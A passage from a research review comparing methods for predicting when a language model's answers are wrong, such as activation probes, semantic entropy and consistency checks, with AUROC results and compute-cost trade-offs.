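| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0 | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness labels | 0 | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of the sampled answers' meanings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student trained on the sampled meanings | 0 | 0.708 | 0.623 |

Replacing semantic entropy with a probe that predicts it lowered AUROC by about 0.04 but saved 32 samples and up to 1,024 comparisons between them per question. Collecting the training data took 32 samples for each of 4,000 questions, or 128,000 in all. Semantic entropy would need as many for 4,000 new questions, so a busy system would soon save more samples than the training data required, provided its questions stayed similar to the training set. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) is set up to test that condition,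 since it trains probes on TriviaQA and tests them on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each type of sample-based probe uses scores from the same 16 extra samples.

On both question sets, the probe trained on correctness labels did better than the one trained to predict semantic entropy. On MMLU, its mean score was also higher than that of real sampling, but the difference was smaller than the variation between models. An operator with a few thousand labeled answers may therefore get better results by training a probe on correctness than on agreement. These results call for some caution because Qwen3 8B judged which answers were right, including its own.

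*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with a check that asks the model two questions, but it uses them to predict sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems rather than wrong answers. The two-question check had an AUROC of 0.668, the probe about 0.76, and a confidence baseline, a fitted entropy score, 0.727. The difference between the probe and the entropy score was well within the margin of error, so again neither method clearly beat the baseline, which takes little compute.

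Probes need access to a model's activations, which rules them out for most commercial systems. With that access, a probe could also be used to choose which answers to check with related questions. This probe should be trained on correctness labels, because one that accurately predicts agreement will give low priority to wrong answers that the model gives consistently.
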